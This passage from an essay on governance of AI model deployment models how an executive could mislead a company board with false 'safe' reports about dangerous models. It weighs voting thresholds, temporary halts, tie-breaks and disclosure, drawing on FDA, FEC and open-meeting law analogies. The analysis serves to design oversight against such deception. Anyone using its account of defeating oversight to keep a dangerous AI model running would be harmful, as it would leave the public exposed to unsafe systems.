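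If warning the accused would let them destroy records, expose a source or pressure the people who will vote, the board should delay hearing their answer. It should first copy the records and, if the danger is urgent, take temporary action, but still hear the answer before doing anything permanent. Similarly, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause.

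### Putting the high threshold on deployment

So far, a model could run unless the seven-member board voted to halt it. Suppose instead that a model can run only if the board approves it. As before, 30 of 100 models are safe and 70 are dangerous, and each director will accept a "safe" report as long as no more than 30 of those she receives are false.

The executive now has to win an approval instead of blocking a halt. If approval takes k votes, each wrongful one uses up k false reports. The directors will accept 210 between them, so the highest share of dangerous models that the executive can get approved is:

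210 / (70 × k) = 3/k

That gives 75% at four votes, 60% at five and 43% at seven. If a halt requires the same number of votes, raising that number has the opposite effect.

| Votes required | Dangerous models kept running, if the votes are needed to halt | Dangerous models approved, if the votes are needed to deploy | Safe models blocked, if the votes are needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 0.3% |
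| 5 | 100% | 60% | 3% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| 7 | 100% | 43% | 52% |

*The last column assumes that each director independently votes against a safe model 10% of the time.*

A high voting threshold protects the public only if it applies to the dangerous act, which can be shutting a model down rather than deploying it. If hospitals depend on a model, switching it off without warning may do more harm than leaving it on for another week.

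At four votes, the reversal makes no difference to this attack, since the executive needs four directors either way. But with the reversal, the model stays off if the board can't agree or if directors abstain or stay away.

The last column shows how each threshold affects safe models. Even if each director is right about a safe model 90% of the time, all seven will approve it only 0.9^7, or 48%, of the time. Out of 100 models, raising the threshold from four votes to five prevents about ten wrongful approvals and blocks less than one extra safe model. Raising it from six to seven prevents five wrongful approvals and blocks about 11 extra safe models. Mistaken votes against approval would also defeat some of the executive's attempts, so the true numbers of wrongful approvals would be somewhat lower. Requiring unanimity also gives a single disloyal or stubborn director a veto.

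No voting threshold lowers the executive's success rate below 43%, the rate with one public report. If the directors compare their reports, requiring four votes protects them from this attack as well as requiring seven, and is a much smaller obstacle to safe models.

US drug law went through a similar reversal. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused thousands of birth defects in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required the agency's approval before a new drug could be sold. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them better. Critics replied that the decline had begun before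 1962, so the law can't explain all of it.

The Federal Election Commission, by contrast, needs four votes to open an investigation, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats. Three commissioners from one party can therefore block an investigation from opening.

### Temporary halts, ties and escalation

Reversing the default does not help with a model that the board has already approved. For such a model, the board could let any two directors order a 14-day halt. To prevent a halt, the executive would have to send "safe" to six directors instead of four, which cuts the executive's success rate from 75% to 50%. The halt also gives the directors time to compare reports and expose the scheme.

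The halt should expire after 14 days unless a majority renews it, and the same evidence should not justify a second halt. Otherwise two directors who had fallen for a forged warning, or who wanted to help a competitor, could keep a safe model off indefinitely. Days when the company is late with records the board has requested should not count toward the 14, because the executive could otherwise withhold the records until the halt expired.

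A six-member board can also tie. At Anthropic, the chief executive would then normally decide. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, gives some theoretical support for letting one person decide. In his committee model, a leader often makes better decisions than a majority vote, because members spend less of the discussion promoting their own interests. He finds that it may also help to have someone other than the leader run the discussion, to guarantee everyone a hearing.

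The voting model supports having one person decide for a different reason, which is that the executive could fool a director deciding alone only 43% of the time, compared with 75% for seven directors who never compare notes. But the executive has the advantage if the person deciding is an ally, and a lone director has no colleagues to correct her honest mistakes. The tie-breaker on a safety motion should at least be someone who did not approve the disputed report.

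The board could instead keep the model off during a tie and, if the tie lasts a week, send the question to a named outside body with the whole file and written reasons from both sides. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a natural candidate, though it currently relies on the same company reports as the board. If the executive had more influence over the outside body than over the directors, he would have a reason to cause ties.

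### When the law keeps members from comparing notes

Many public officials, unlike company directors, can't phone one another whenever they like. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers US federal agencies run by several members, most of them presidential appointees. Under the Act, members hold a meeting whenever enough of them to act for the agency deliberate together about its business. The agency must normally announce a meeting a week ahead and let the public watch, although it can close the meeting for reasons such as protecting an investigation.

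When the Federal Trade Commission has all five members, two commissioners can talk privately because they are not a quorum. When only two or three are in office, two are a quorum, so a private conversation between them about a pending case may break the law. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the law doesn't cover informal background discussions, but two commissioners comparing what a company had told them about a case might well be deliberating. Commissioners often communicate through their aides instead, or vote separately on papers that staff circulate. If a company lobbied each of them separately, they would be in much the same position as the seven directors who never compare reports.

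California's Brown Act, which covers local bodies such as the Los Angeles air regulator, has a similar effect. A majority of members may not discuss the body's business through a chain of private conversations, but staff may brief members one at a time if they don't pass on what other members said. A dishonest official could tell each member something different, and the members could lawfully compare their versions only in a public meeting or in groups smaller than a majority.

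These laws exist to stop officials from making decisions in secret, and repealing them would bring that problem back. Written disclosure avoids most of the conflict. If every private briefing goes into a file that all the members and, where possible, the public can read, members can find contradictions between briefings without meeting in private. The 1976 act requires something like this in formal hearings, where an agency must put improper private approaches about the merits of a case on the public record.

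### Does procedure help the attacker delay?

Each of these rules gives someone a reason to ask for more time. Suppose an executive wants to keep a dangerous model running and gains three days each from a late file, an argument over who should run a new test, a request to reply, an outside review and an escalation. The model then runs for another 15 days without the executive breaking any rule.

The objection is strongest when the executive loses nothing by delay. If a temporary halt is in force, the model stays off during those 15 days, so the company has good reason to produce its records quickly. A competitor who wanted the halt to last would then have a reason to delay, so the board also needs an overall deadline. Anyone asking for an extension should have to say in writing what new evidence the extra time would produce, and a majority should have to agree.

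A board that is short of time can also leave out the steps with the least evidence behind them, such as a table of competing hypotheses, which takes hours to fill in and has not made analysts more accurate. A shared file takes little more work to prepare than the separate papers directors already receive, and reading out seven sealed estimates takes a few minutes.
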